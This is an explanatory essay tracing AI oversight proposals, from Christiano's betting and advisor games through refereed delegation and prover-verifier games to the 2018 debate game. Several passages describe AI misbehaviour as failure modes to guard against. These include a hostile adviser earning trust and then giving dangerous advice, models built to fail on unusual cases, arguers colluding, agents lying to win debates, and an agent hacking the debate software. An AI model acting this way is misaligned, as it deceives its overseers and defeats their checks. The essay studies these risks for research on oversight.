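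These figures are optimistic in two ways. At the largest permitted stake, luck alone would typically move an arguer's total by as much as the whole pool, so a cautious Judy would set the stakes much lower. At a fifth of the limit, the total staked on 100 claims is only twice the pool. Also, a stake of 60 points doesn't usually justify spending 60 minutes of Judy's time, because she has to pay the winner. If Alice and Bob each think they have a 60% chance, stakes of 60 points leave her with a profit of only 20. The profit is close to the stake only if both arguers are almost certain they will win. The scheme could still save a lot of time in an argument with thousands of claims, but it might save very little in one with only a few.

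### Settling without the judge

Alice and Bob together lose money by bringing a dispute to Judy. If each thinks they have a 60% chance of winning and stakes 300 dollars, the winner gets back only 500 of the 600 dollars. They would do better to spend, say, 20 dollars on finding out which of them is wrong, and then bet at odds that reflect the answer.

Christiano called this "talking it out". The arguers could do more research, consult an expert, or pay Judy a few attention points for her opinion on one key issue. They could also talk to Judy's friends, since they need to predict her opinion. Each arguer benefits from correcting their own mistakes and from the other correcting theirs.

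Christiano wrote that his motive for this scheme was "delegating decision-making to very intelligent machines", whose time would matter much less than the overseer's. It might therefore be worthwhile for two AI systems to spend the equivalent of years on research to save a person an hour.

### Where the bets could mislead the judge

To tell whether the bets would pay for a hearing, Judy needs to know roughly how long it will take. Christiano suggested that she could guess, that Alice and Bob could bet on the length, or that Alice could bet that Bob would agree with her after a certain amount of effort. He didn't know which would work best. The estimate probably shouldn't include time spent on disputes about subclaims, because Judy is paid separately for hearing those.

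Mistakes about how Judy would decide could be more serious. If Alice and Bob both overestimate their own chances, their bets pay for a hearing and Judy finds out who was right. But suppose they both think there is a 90% chance that she would side with Alice, when she would in fact side with Bob. Their odds agree, so Judy accepts the 90% and never hears the argument. Alice and Bob never discover their mistake either, because they only see Judy's decisions when their predictions differ. Christiano expected the scheme to work best if they often argue about similar topics, which would at least give them more chances to learn how she decides.

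Sebastian Marshall, a reader of the 2020 repost, suggested something that might help with this: the arguers would state their premises, the evidence for each one, and a number for how strongly they thought each step followed. Anyone who disagreed with a number could bet against it. A third person who understood Judy better could then profit by betting on Bob, which would force a hearing.

Marshall also doubted that sensible people would bet at the odds they believed in. Someone who is 99% sure of a claim should in theory accept odds of 80:1, since that bet breaks even at just under 98.8%. Marshall would have refused, because an opponent willing to bet at those odds may well have noticed something. If the real chance of a mistake is one in fifty, the fair odds are only 49:1. Some of this caution is good, because Alice should become less confident when she learns that Bob is confident. But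 if both are more cautious than that, the gap between their odds shrinks and there may not be enough money to pay for a hearing that Judy needs.

Another commenter, cousin_it, objected that the odds would depend on which arguer was richer or more willing to take risks, and so wouldn't reflect the probability of anything. Christiano replied that the scheme only needs someone who thinks Judy would agree with them and is willing to risk as much as her time is worth. If nobody can afford that, Judy can risk her own time by giving each side a budget of minutes of her attention to bet with. He thought this would be fine as long as the budget was large compared with the size of the disagreement.

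cousin_it's other objection was that Alice and Bob could work together to mislead Judy, particularly on questions with more than two possible answers, and that this was especially frightening if they were AI systems. Christiano accepted much of this. The scheme works if one of the experts argues for the truth. If both want Judy to answer "yes" and the right answer is "no", she is in trouble even with only two options. With more options than experts, it is less likely that anyone happens to want the right one. He wrote that the scheme generally relies on "some density of experts who want to argue for the truth".

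I think the most important weakness for the intended use is that Alice and Bob come to Judy with their own opinions about what she should believe, and the bets only give them a reason to be careful about how they promote those opinions. The bets also make it cheaper for them to agree than to disagree, which helps if both are honest but is harmful otherwise. In the 2018 debate game, the developers choose each agent's goal, and one agent can only win if the other loses.

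### Robin Hanson's markets in scientific claims

Robin Hanson had proposed using bets to settle intellectual disputes more than twenty years earlier. *Could Gambling Save Science* (Hanson, 1990) complained that academics earn rewards mainly for telling a good story, not for being right, which is similar to the problem facing Christiano's employer. Hanson proposed a market called "idea futures", in which people would bet on how a scientific controversy would eventually turn out.

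In Hanson's simplest example, a bank sells a pair of coupons for 10 dollars. One pays 10 dollars if it rains on Monday and the other pays 10 dollars if it doesn't, so the bank takes no risk. If people will pay 3.20 dollars for the first coupon, the market's estimate of the chance of rain is 32%. For a scientific question, a panel of judges would rule on an agreed date, perhaps a century later for a theory like continental drift.

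Several details of Hanson's proposal resemble Christiano's scheme. The judges' fee comes out of the stakes, which gives traders a reason to "settle out of court" by selling before the judging date. Hanson suggested a separate market on whether a piece of evidence was relevant, so people could bet on part of a dispute. He also discussed badly worded claims, strangers who offer suspiciously good bets, and people's attitudes to risk. He expected those attitudes to have little effect unless people who liked risk tended to hold particular beliefs, or the stakes came close to a trader's total wealth.

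Hanson also had a way to pay for judging when the stakes were too small to cover it. Suppose a market holds only 10 dollars, the judges may take at most 10% of it, and a meteorologist charges 5 dollars for a verdict. The 10 dollars go into a gamble that pays 50 dollars if it wins. After a win, 10% covers the meteorologist's fee. After a loss, all the coupons become worthless and nobody needs a verdict. Something similar might help Judy with the mistakes that Alice and Bob share, because she would sometimes hear a dispute even when their odds agreed.

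But the two proposals have different purposes. Hanson wanted a public estimate of what careful people would eventually conclude, and his judges could wait for better evidence or train for the task. Christiano wanted to help one person with little time make a decision now, and used bets on subclaims to guide her through an argument she couldn't follow as a whole. Neither Christiano's essay nor the comments on it mention Hanson, so any influence is undocumented.

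Hanson's later Overcoming Bias post, *markets that explain via markets to pick a best*, came closer to Christiano's use of a judge. People submit explanations, or anything else that a judge can compare, and others bet on which submission will win a prize. After the deadline, the organiser draws two submissions at random, favouring those with higher prices, and an expensive but trusted judge chooses between them. Traders have to predict the judge's taste for every submission, but the judge makes only one comparison. A reader worried that the explanation the judge found most satisfying would win even if another was more accurate, which is also a problem with Judy, the judge in Christiano's scheme.

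### Later bets on what a person will think

Evan Hubinger proposed a version for training AI systems in 2020, in *AI safety via market making*. One model predicts what a person will think about a question after hearing the arguments. A second model looks for an argument that would move the person as far as possible from that prediction. If the first model predicts a 70% chance that the person will say yes, the second might find an argument that would lower that to 40%. The first model then revises its prediction, and the two models repeat the process until the prediction stops changing. The developers keep the first model and discard the second. As with Judy's odds, the result is an estimate of what somebody would believe after a hearing that may never take place. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) lists market making and amplification among the alternatives to debate.

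Hubinger thanked Christiano for discussing the ideas and noted their similarity to an older proposal by Katja Grace, "How to buy a truth from a liar", which was to reward a liar whenever their information changes your mind. Christiano had considered Grace's proposal and decided it wouldn't work, because the liar could earn more by splitting the information into very small pieces. For example, a liar with evidence on both sides could alternate between them and collect a reward each time you changed your mind. To avoid this, Hubinger proposed training the second model to optimize only for the effect of its next argument, which would remove the incentive to save anything for later.

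A commenter on Hubinger's post pointed out that the first model learns only to predict what a person would think after reading a certain number of arguments, without trusting whoever wrote them. The hope for a debate of the same length is that the winning answer is the one a person would reach by inspecting an exponentially larger tree of arguments. Christiano's bets on subclaims were meant to give Judy a similar advantage, since she could rely on the odds for a claim without reading the arguments beneath it.

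## Choosing between a friendly and a hostile adviser

Judy could learn from her bets what she would probably believe after hearing an argument, but she might rely on the odds without understanding the argument. In *Advisor games*, Christiano tried to define what it would take for a person to understand an AI system's decisions. Developers often know from testing that a machine-learning model works, but know little about how it works. He thought this ignorance was an important part of most AI risk scenarios, and asked whether developers could make a system's reasoning understandable without making the system much less powerful.

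Under Christiano's definition, someone who understands why a decision is good can use explanations of that decision and a bad one to tell them apart, without trying both. For instance, a computer-vision algorithm would be understandable if it could convince a blind person that its output was correct. The explanation could be a conversation, and other AI systems could join in to point out flaws. Christiano expected a fixed explanation to be inadequate for most realistic tasks.

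Under this definition, a complete description of a neural network doesn't make it understandable unless the description helps someone choose between good and bad decisions. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues drew a similar distinction between explaining how a model reached an answer and making the answer easy to check.

### The rules of the game

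Christiano turned the definition into a game that researchers could build around almost any machine-learning task. In each round, two advisers each propose a decision, and a human judge talks to both before accepting one. The friendly adviser tries to maximize the judge's score on the task, and the hostile adviser tries to minimize it. The judge doesn't know at the start which adviser is which.

His main example is medical diagnosis. Suppose a patient has chest pain, and one adviser proposes a blood clot in the lung while the other proposes a strained muscle. The second adviser might mention that the patient was moving furniture yesterday. The first might reply that a strained muscle wouldn't explain the patient's low blood oxygen. The advisers can also cite earlier cases, show the judge files, or suggest a calculation, such as how often patients with these symptoms turned out to have a clot.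 They can exchange much more material than a person could read, and the judge can inspect any part of it.

To solve the game, researchers have to supply an algorithm for the friendly adviser and a procedure for the judge that together get the judge good results however the hostile adviser behaves. A judge who tossed a coin would pick the friendly adviser half the time, so the explanations are useful only if the judge does better than that.

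The hostile adviser has a different aim from team B, the critic in *Adversarial collaboration*. Suppose the friendly adviser makes a mistake and proposes a strained muscle when the patient has a clot. The hostile adviser has no reason to expose the mistake, because the patient is already going to get the wrong treatment, whereas team B would earn its reward by exposing it. (In the 2018 debate game, neither agent has a good or bad purpose from the start, and each chooses which answer to defend.)

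### Checking the calculation instead of the decision

Christiano pointed out that his own game has "a glaring flaw". Suppose the developers already have a diagnosis program that works well. The friendly adviser runs the program and reports its output, and the judge plans to trust whichever adviser did this. The hostile adviser will claim to have run it too, so the judge has to find out who is telling the truth. This is surprisingly easy, even for a judge who could never run the program alone.

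Suppose the program takes a million steps. The advisers agree about what the computer's memory contained at the start, because they have the same program and the same patient, but they disagree about what it contained at the end. The judge asks both what it contained halfway through. If their answers match, they must disagree about something in the second half, and if not, about something in the first half. The judge then asks about the middle of that half, and so on, a method called bisection.

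| Question | Step the judge asks about | Do the advisers agree? | Where the dispute must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | Yes | Between steps 500,000 and 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 750,000 | No | Between steps 500,000 and 750,000 |
| 3 | 625,000 | Yes | Between steps 625,000 and 750,000 |
| 4 | 687,500 | Yes | Between steps 687,500 and 750,000 |

Twenty questions are enough to narrow a million steps down to one, because $2^{20}$ is slightly more than a million. A billion steps would take only 30 questions. The remaining step might be the addition of two numbers, which the judge can check by hand.

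The memory could hold a billion values, far too many for the judge to compare after every question, so the advisers summarise it with a Merkle tree. An adviser applies a hash function such as SHA-256 to each pair of neighbouring values, then to each pair of results, until one hash is left. Changing any value in the memory would change this final hash, so the judge only has to compare the advisers' two final hashes, which are short strings.

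The final hash also commits the adviser to one account of what the memory held. The adviser could change that account later only by finding different contents with the same hash, which is infeasible in practice. To prove what a single value was, the adviser reveals that value and the neighbouring hash at each level of the tree. For a billion values, this takes about 30 hashes, or less than a kilobyte. Once the judge has narrowed the dispute to one step, the advisers reveal the few values that step uses, and the judge can work out whose next hash is wrong.

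The judge will now do well for as long as the program does, but won't have learned anything about the patient. Suppose the program learned from the records of hospitals that rarely tested young people for clots, so it tends to diagnose their chest pain as a strained muscle. If the friendly adviser runs it on a 25-year-old with a clot, bisection will confirm that the adviser did every calculation correctly, because the fault is in what the program learned. As Christiano put it, the purpose of the game was to avoid trusting algorithms, but this solution only avoids trusting the people or machines that run them.

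### Refereed delegation of computation

Cryptographers had already developed this procedure for cloud computing. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, by Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011), considers a client with a weak computer who gives the same program to several powerful servers. The client can determine the correct result as long as at least one server is honest. The number of rounds grows logarithmically with the length of the computation. Their prototype, Quin, worked on ordinary Windows programs. A journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), gave this kind of protocol its name.

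van den Hooff, Kaashoek and Zeldovich, in *VerSum*, a related system for computations over large public records such as Bitcoin's, describe how Quin settles a dispute. The client asks two servers to commit to the state of the computation after half of the steps, then after a quarter or three quarters, until it finds a state they agree on followed by one they don't. Quin keeps the program's memory in a Merkle tree. This is the procedure that Christiano outlined, with servers in place of advisers.

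Christiano cited no source for the procedure and said only that the judge could do it "without any advanced technology". He may have taken it from the work on refereed delegation, which has the same two rival parties, logarithmic number of rounds and Merkle trees, but he could also have put it together himself from standard parts. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) note in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that repeated halving of a computation was already used in many classical proofs about PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the question. They also mention work from 1997 by Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian in which two powerful rivals try to convince a much weaker verifier.

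The dates fit either explanation. Christiano probably wrote *Advisor games* after his essay on expert advice, which Arbital hosts, because he said in that essay that he hoped to discuss understandability soon. The essay belongs to his AI control blog, which he started well after Canetti and colleagues described Quin in 2011, so he could have known about their work.

Cloud customers don't have Christiano's problem, because they chose the program and only want to know whether the servers ran it. The same is true of people who pay somebody else to train a neural network. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapted refereed delegation to that case. The referee finds the training step at which two providers diverged, then the first operation within that step on which they differ, and recomputes only that operation. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run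 the model.

Different hardware may add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different results, so two honest providers could appear to disagree. Arun and colleagues wrote software that keeps the order the same, which added about 60% overhead to training and running a small Llama model. The shortcut Christiano wanted to exclude is therefore practical for at least some real language models.

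### Ruling out the shortcut

Christiano suggested four changes to the game and did not find any of them very satisfactory.

The rules could stop the advisers from proving that they trained their models in an approved way by limiting how much data they keep from training or how much time they have to repeat it. Figures from Arun and colleagues give an idea of how strict the limits would need to be. A provider that saves 20 checkpoints while training an 8-billion-parameter model needs a few hundred gigabytes of storage and has to repeat less than 6% of the training to settle a dispute. With 100 checkpoints, it needs a few terabytes and has to repeat about 1%. Even under a strict limit, if the judge already trusts a particular finished model, the advisers could still prove which of them ran it, because running a model on one patient takes far less computation than training it.

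That gap would close if the judge knew nothing about the friendly adviser's algorithm. The judge then couldn't tell a trustworthy algorithm from an untrustworthy one, or know how well different algorithms perform. This seems the most promising of the four changes, because the shortcut only works if the judge knows which algorithm to trust. But Christiano would still allow the judge a short briefing on how to interpret the advisers' explanations. A SHA-256 hash identifying the approved program is only 64 characters long, so someone would have to make sure the briefing didn't include one.

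He also considered requiring the judge to use a simple procedure, or one that could work for many algorithms and tasks. This requirement looks weak on its own, because bisection is fairly simple and works for any program that both advisers can run step by step.

The remaining option is to leave the rules unchanged and ask people to follow their spirit. Researchers would inspect each solution and reject it if it amounted to trusting the algorithm, or if it would stop working once the algorithm broke down. That is the right thing to ask, but two people could inspect the same solution and disagree. It might help to run an experiment in which researchers secretly damage the friendly adviser's model so that it misses clots in young patients, then see whether the explanations still lead the judge to accept its diagnoses.

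The judge learns much more from bisection when the disputed step is reasoning that a person can evaluate. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The researcher writes a plan in ordinary language that includes leaving out any study with a clear methodological flaw. One AI model carries out the plan, and a second model can stop it at any step that looks wrong. If the first model leaves out a study and estimates a 3/4 chance that people would find a clear flaw in it, human raters look at that study, and the first model wins if roughly three quarters of them see the flaw.

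This still checks whether the model followed instructions, but the researcher wrote the instructions and people judge the disputed step. In another version, closer to what Christiano wanted, the model proposes its own plan and has to justify it, and its rival can dispute the justification too. This version requires the model to write out its reasoning in steps that people could check given enough time, and a network that recognises a clot in a scan may not be able to do that.

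### Settling most disagreements without the judge

In many tasks, asking a person about every decision would take far too long. Christiano gave the example of a robot deciding how to move one of its joints during a fraction of a second. Suppose a robot made 100 decisions a second, or 360,000 an hour. If the advisers disagreed about 1% of them and the judge spent a minute on each disagreement, the judge would need 60 hours for each hour of the robot's work.

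He therefore added an arbiter, which makes every decision and consults the judge only occasionally. The arbiter has to be fast and use few resources, so it is too simple to do the task itself or to tell good answers from bad ones. It lets the advisers try to resolve their disagreement by "talking it out", the phrase he also used in his betting scheme, and calls the judge if they can't. It also remembers the advisers between rounds, so it can learn to ignore one that usually gives bad advice. Researchers now have to supply a strategy for the arbiter as well, and the judge has to get good results without hearing too many disputes.

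In the betting scheme, Alice and Bob had a reason to settle because a hearing cost them money. A hostile adviser in this game has no money at stake, so its main reason to concede is to protect its reputation with the arbiter. For example, the arbiter might call the judge for the first ten disputes, then follow the adviser who won most of them and send one in a thousand later disputes to the judge as a check. With the figures above, the judge would hear about 14 disputes in the hour instead of 3,600.

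This strategy fails if the hostile adviser is more capable than the friendly one. The hostile adviser could give better advice in the first ten disputes, earn the judge's trust, and then give bad advice about a movement that could injure someone. The judge would probably not hear about that decision until afterwards. Christiano didn't specify a strategy that would avoid this.

### When the hostile adviser is more capable

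Christiano wanted a solution to work against any hostile adviser that the research community could come up with. Other researchers would try to design one that defeated it, and if they all failed, everyone could provisionally accept the solution. But their failure doesn't mean much if they know less than the people who built the friendly adviser. Suppose one team is much better than anyone else at programming eloquent explanations, and its judge believes the more eloquent adviser. The team will win until somebody builds an equally eloquent hostile adviser. Christiano suggested that researchers could reject solutions that seemed to rely on this kind of private information, which he compared to a "secret handshake".

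A friendly adviser and a judge can also develop a private code without anyone intending it. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) studies a system called Arthur that classifies an image after seeing only a small part of it. A friendly system, Merlin, chooses a part to help Arthur, and a hostile one, Morgana, chooses a part to mislead him. Arthur isn't told which of them chose the part, and he may answer that he doesn't know the image's class.

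Suppose the images show boats and islands, and sea and sky are equally common in both. Without Morgana, Merlin could show Arthur some sea whenever the image contains a boat and some sky whenever it contains an island. Arthur would always be right, even though neither sea nor sky is evidence of what the image contains. Morgana can mislead Arthur by showing him the sky from a picture of a boat. He then has to stop relying on sea and sky, and Merlin has to show him something that distinguishes boats from islands, such as part of the boat.

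Wäldchen and colleagues proved a lower bound on how informative Merlin's choices are, based on how often Arthur succeeds with Merlin's help and how often he avoids being fooled by Morgana. The bound doesn't require any of the three to play perfectly, but it depends on how strong Morgana is compared with Merlin.

They also found that a code can sometimes work even with a hostile adviser. In their example, one class contains six pictures that each show a different fish, and a seventh that shows six different fruits. The other class contains six pictures that each show one of those fruits, and a seventh that shows all six fish. Each fish appears once in each class, so seeing one doesn't help identify the class. But if Arthur takes any fish as a sign of the first class and any fruit as a sign of the second, he will be right about 12 of the 14 pictures, and Morgana can't change that. The bound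 for a whole dataset therefore has to allow for how unevenly such features are spread.

Christiano also considered letting the judge compare the advisers without hearing explanations. Each adviser commits to a model. The judge then tests both models on random cases the advisers haven't seen and trusts the more accurate one. This is likely to work if later cases resemble the test cases. If they don't, the hostile adviser can supply a model designed to do well on ordinary patients and fail on unusual ones.

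A model that fails deliberately probably needs extra machinery to recognise when to fail, so the judge could also penalise complexity. In the invented figures below, the judge subtracts a penalty from the number of correct diagnoses.

| Model | Correct diagnoses out of 1,000 | Penalty for complexity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly adviser's model | 960 | 40 | 920 |
| Hostile adviser's model, equally accurate | 960 | 42 | 918 |
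| Hostile adviser's model, slightly more accurate | 963 | 42 | 921 |

The penalty exposes the hostile adviser if the two advisers are equally good at building models. But if the hostile adviser can get three more diagnoses right, it wins, and the judge will rely on a model that fails exactly when an unusual patient arrives. Christiano called the approach "extremely brittle" for this reason. He thought an adequate solution should work against a very broad class of adversaries, without assuming that the friendly adviser is at least as capable as the hostile one.

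Kirchner and colleagues accepted a limit of this kind when they trained language models to write solutions that are easy to check. A larger model wrote solutions to grade-school maths problems, sometimes in a helpful role and sometimes in a sneaky role, where it was rewarded for convincing wrong answers. A smaller model estimated whether each solution was correct. Their definition requires the smaller model to reject wrong solutions only from models in the same family as the helpful one, because they wanted to know whether one system could trust another of a certain size, architecture and training. A more capable adversary from outside the family might still fool it.

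They also found that a model trained to write checkable solutions was less accurate than one trained only to get the right answer, a loss they called a "legibility tax". However, people with limited time found the more accurate model's solutions harder to evaluate. This tradeoff bears on Christiano's question about keeping systems powerful.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes reducing the tax by dividing the work. A solver finds the answer, a faithful translator writes a convincing proof of it, and a sneaky translator writes a convincing proof of a wrong answer. The sneaky translator receives the correct answer in advance, so it doesn't have to solve the problem to know which answer to avoid. This gives the hostile side some of the information that Christiano thought it needed, but developers can do this only for problems whose answers they already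 know.

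## What the 2018 paper defined that earlier proposals had not

The game in *Advisor games* required somebody to build a friendly adviser and somebody else to build a hostile one. Irving and colleagues instead proposed training a single AI system to argue against a copy of itself, without telling either copy which answer to defend. They needed a game that two identical agents could play many times, with a judge's verdict as the only reward.

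### The rules of the debate game

The simplest version has five steps:

1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge looks at the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which agent wins.
5. One agent's win is the other's loss, so each agent tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

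The judge also needs a rule, written in ordinary language, for choosing the winner. Irving and colleagues suggested "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The agents can also see background material along with the question, such as a CV and links to past work if the question is whether to interview a job applicant.

The two experts in the Arbital essay on expert advice already competed for a single reward, but Irving and colleagues explained why they wanted to keep the reward zero-sum. They considered rewarding both agents whenever both were honest, but developers have no definition of honesty to base that reward on. The agents could tell lies that were consistent with each other, and both would be rewarded. If only one agent can win, an agent that keeps quiet about the other's lie may give up a chance to win.

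The same reasoning applies to a series of debates. Two agents that remembered earlier games might try to trade favours, with Alice letting Bob win today in return for a win tomorrow. But with each favour, one agent loses exactly what the other gains, so an agent can do just as well by treating each debate separately. Irving and colleagues noted that a sufficiently capable agent might get around this by hacking the software that runs the debates and recording a win for both sides every time.

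### How one line of argument can stand in for many

In the holiday example, Alice's answer is Alaska and Bob's is Bali. Suppose the debate ended there, and the judge could always tell which of two destinations was better. Two answers would then be enough to find the best destination of all, without the judge having to consider the hundreds of places that neither agent mentioned. If Alice named anywhere but the best destination, Bob would name a better one and win, so Alice could win only by naming the best.

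Real judges make mistakes even when comparing two answers, so the agents go on to argue about the passport and the expedited service. The debate ends when one agent resigns because it doesn't expect another statement to change the judge's mind, not when the judge feels sure.

The agents leave out nearly everything they could say about the choice. They could also mention that Bali has nicer beaches, that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, that it is currently February, or that Hawaii is both warm and in the United States. Each point has possible replies, which can be answered in turn. With ten plausible choices for each statement, a debate of six statements could go a million different ways, and the judge hears only one of them.

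One line of argument can be enough because the agents choose which one the judge hears. Suppose Bob can think of ten objections to Alaska. If Alice has no answer to one of them, a strong Bob will use it. If Bob makes his best objection and Alice answers it, the other nine would probably have failed too. The same applies to Alice's choice of reply. A debate is therefore evidence about arguments that nobody made, though much weaker evidence if the agents are weak. Irving and colleagues compared this to an amateur watching two professionals play Go. The amateur can't evaluate the moves but can see who won, and the winner is probably the better player.

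The agents have to argue in a way that most people would find odd. If Alice suggests Alaska, Bob counters with Bali, and Alice then says "Wait, no...Hawaii!", she loses, because Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska. Bob also needs to refute only one of Alice's points, whereas speakers in debating competitions lose marks if they leave an argument unanswered. Irving and colleagues worried that a judge might still believe an emotionally convincing point after Bob had shown that another of Alice's points was misleading. They thought judges might need explicit instructions about this rule.

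In an online discussion of the paper by Irving and colleagues, a reader asked why Alice would mention the passport if she knew Bob had a strong reply. Under optimal play she presumably wouldn't, and would instead find a better objection to Bali or start with a different destination. Irving called the example overly simple and said he was also dissatisfied with the available picture of what a near-optimal debate looks like.

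The same reader asked what the agents would argue about if they gave the same answer. Irving replied that if the shared answer is true, the rest of the debate doesn't matter. He thought the important question was whether agents would be drawn towards agreeing even when the shared answer was slightly wrong.

### Letting each agent choose its side

Team B in *Adversarial collaboration* has to attack whatever team A proposes, and the hostile adviser has to make the judge do badly. In a debate, each agent can defend any answer. Irving and colleagues argued against rewarding an agent specifically for fooling the judge, because developers do not know in advance what counts as fooling and because doing so would train the agent to deceive.

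The first reason matters especially for questions that nobody can check. Developers can train Christiano's two advisers if they can measure how well the judge does, for example by waiting for a test that confirms a diagnosis. Without that measurement, they don't know when to reward either adviser. The debate game needs only the judge's verdict, which is always available.

An agent may lie even if nobody has told it to, because it will defend a false answer if it expects to win that way. Debate therefore depends on lies being harder to tell than to refute.

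An agent can also say that it doesn't know the answer, but it must convince the judge that its ignorance is justified. Otherwise it could give the same reply to every question. Alice might argue that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare, and Bob would have to find an advantage of Bali that she couldn't offset with an advantage of Alaska. Irving and colleagues also described a dispute about who would win a long board game. Alice claims that the game will go on too long for a debate of 100 steps to settle. The agents then play 100 moves, with Bob trying to win and Alice trying to delay him, and Alice's claim is wrong if Bob wins within those moves.

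One of the two debate agents has to win, so "nobody can tell" becomes an answer that an agent can defend. This partly replaces the ties in the Arbital essay about the employer. Developers would notice if agents claimed ignorance so often that debate was useless, but they might miss a case where one agent should have admitted ignorance and the other failed to show it.

### Committing to an answer first

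Christiano let team A change its plan during the rebuttals. In the debate game, both agents state their answers before the argument starts, and an agent that abandons its answer loses.

For example, suppose the question is when somebody took a photograph, and the right answer is 1962. If Bob only had to stop the judge from choosing 1962, he could suggest 1958 when Alice pointed to the cars and 1967 when she pointed to the clothes. Once he has committed to 1958, he has to explain both the cars and the clothes. In a small experiment with images of digits, Irving and colleagues found that the honest side won more often when the liar had to choose a digit in advance. They thought commitment also helped explain why short debates could be powerful, since a liar who commits early has fewer arguments available. The hashes in *Advisor games* serve a similar purpose.

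Commitment also lets the agents debate answers that are too long for the judge to read. If the question asks for a 100-page summary of the effectiveness of quantitative easing, each agent writes its whole summary at the start and then shows the judge the passages that matter. If Bob's summary contained something that would have bad consequences, Alice could warn the judge without revealing most of the summary. The agents can handle a very large question the same way, for instance by revealing small parts of a ten-billion-pixel picture of the sky. They may lie about what a passage or part of the picture means, but the judge has to know that what they reveal is genuine.

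### Training by self-play

Irving and colleagues specified a training method, which Christiano's earlier schemes lacked. They borrowed it from AI systems that had recently become very strong at Go, chess, shogi and Dota 2 by playing against copies of themselves.

In self-play, the same neural network can argue as both Alice and Bob. At first both argue badly, and a slightly better argument is enough to win. When Alice improves, Bob has to find better objections, which forces Alice to improve again, so the developers don't have to prepare increasingly difficult opponents.

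Self-play also changes how strong the critic should be. Christiano wanted team B to be stronger than team A, whereas Irving and colleagues wanted the agents to be about equally strong, because if Alice were much stronger than Bob, she might tell lies that he couldn't refute. Using one network for both is an easy way to match them. But in the discussion of their paper, Christiano didn't expect this to be a large advantage over debates between people, because a network may be better at arguing for one side of a question.

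The agent that speaks first may also have an advantage or a disadvantage. Irving and colleagues suggested three corrections. The agents could make their statements simultaneously, though this may be harder to learn. They could debate the same question twice and switch who speaks first, which would double the judge's reading. Or the judge could compensate one side with extra points, as the second player in Go receives 6.5. Judges would then have to score debates instead of just naming a winner.

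Scores might also discourage desperate arguments. Suppose, using invented figures, that Bob is slightly behind and will certainly lose if he replies honestly. A misleading reply has a 30% chance of fooling the judge and a 70% chance of making him look much worse. If only winning counts, he should mislead the judge. If the judge gives scores between −1 and 1, the honest reply might score −0.2, while the misleading one scores 0.5 if it works and −0.8 if it doesn't. The misleading reply averages −0.41, so honesty is better. But desperation can be useful, because a losing agent may search harder for a subtle, important argument.

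Training could also go in circles. Both agents might become honest and then, with no lies left to expose, lose the ability to expose them. One of them could then go back to lying and win for a while. Developers can sometimes prevent this by training an agent against older versions of its opponent. When Irving and colleagues announced the method on OpenAI's website on 3 May 2018, they wrote that they had no theoretical guarantees about how self-play would perform.

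### Saving the judge's time

Self-play may need far more debates than people could judge, so Irving and colleagues proposed having people judge some of them and training another model on those verdicts to predict most of the rest.

The predictor doesn't have to be as capable as the agents if judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. Developers can test it by comparing its judgment of a debate with a person's. Christiano's betting scheme also relies on predictions of what its judge, Judy, would decide, but Alice and Bob make those predictions and want her to believe particular things, while a separate predictor has no preferred answer. It can still make mistakes that a person wouldn't, and agents rewarded based on its predictions may learn to exploit those mistakes.

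After training, developers can also do without the debate. A user asks a question, the agent gives its answer, and the process stops after step 2. If training has worked, the agent will usually give an answer that it could have defended. A robot would need one debate for each action during training, but none afterward. The agent can still simulate a debate to improve its answer. Christiano's employer, by contrast, needs team B every time team A proposes a plan.

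The drawback is that no opponent can object if the agent meets a question unlike those in its training and answers it badly. Irving and colleagues did not design debate to solve that problem and expected developers to need other methods as well. In the 2023 version by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the second model keeps checking the first after training, and the user trusts an answer only if the second model doesn't point out a flaw.

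### What a limited judge could decide in theory

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory to study how much debate could add to a judge's abilities. They replaced the human judge with a program, $H$, whose running time grows only polynomially with the length of the question, and gave the debating agents unlimited computing power.

Without any agents, the program can answer the questions in P. If one agent supplies a solution, $x$, and the program checks it, they can answer the questions in NP. Now suppose that Alice makes a statement, $x$, and Bob makes a reply, $y$. Alice can win a debate about question $q$ if

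$$\exists x\, \forall y\; H(q, x, y)$$

If Alice and Bob make one statement each, Alice can win when there exists ($\exists$) a statement for her to make such that, for all ($\forall$) replies by Bob, the program sides with her. A third statement adds another "there exists", a fourth adds another "for all", and so on. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that need only a polynomial amount of memory.

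The proof takes only a few lines because it relies on a theorem, given in Michael Sipser's textbook on the theory of computation, that every problem in PSPACE can take this alternating form. Irving and colleagues let Alice choose the statements that go with "there exists" and Bob the ones that go with "for all".

One of their examples is counting the prime numbers up to some limit. A computer needs little memory for this, since it can check one number at a time and keep a running total, but it may need a very long time. There are 25 primes up to 100. Suppose Alice says there are 26. She has to give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts have to add up to 26, so at least one must be wrong. Bob chooses a half whose count he thinks is wrong, and Alice has to divide that half too.

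| Range | Alice's count | Her counts for the two halves | True counts | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 15 and 11 | 15 and 10 | 51–100 |
| 51–100 | 11 | 6 and 5 | 6 and 4 | 76–100 |
| 76–100 | 5 | 2 and 3 | 2 and 2 | 89–100 |
| 89–100 | 3 | 2 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 89–94 |
| 89–94 | 2 | 2 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 89–91 |
| 89–91 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 91 |

Alice has now claimed that 91 is prime. The judge checks and finds that it is 7 times 13, so Bob wins. The judge has done six additions and tested one number. If Alice had said 25 and given true counts throughout, she would have been right about the final number whichever halves Bob disputed. Her best strategy is therefore to give the right total at the start.

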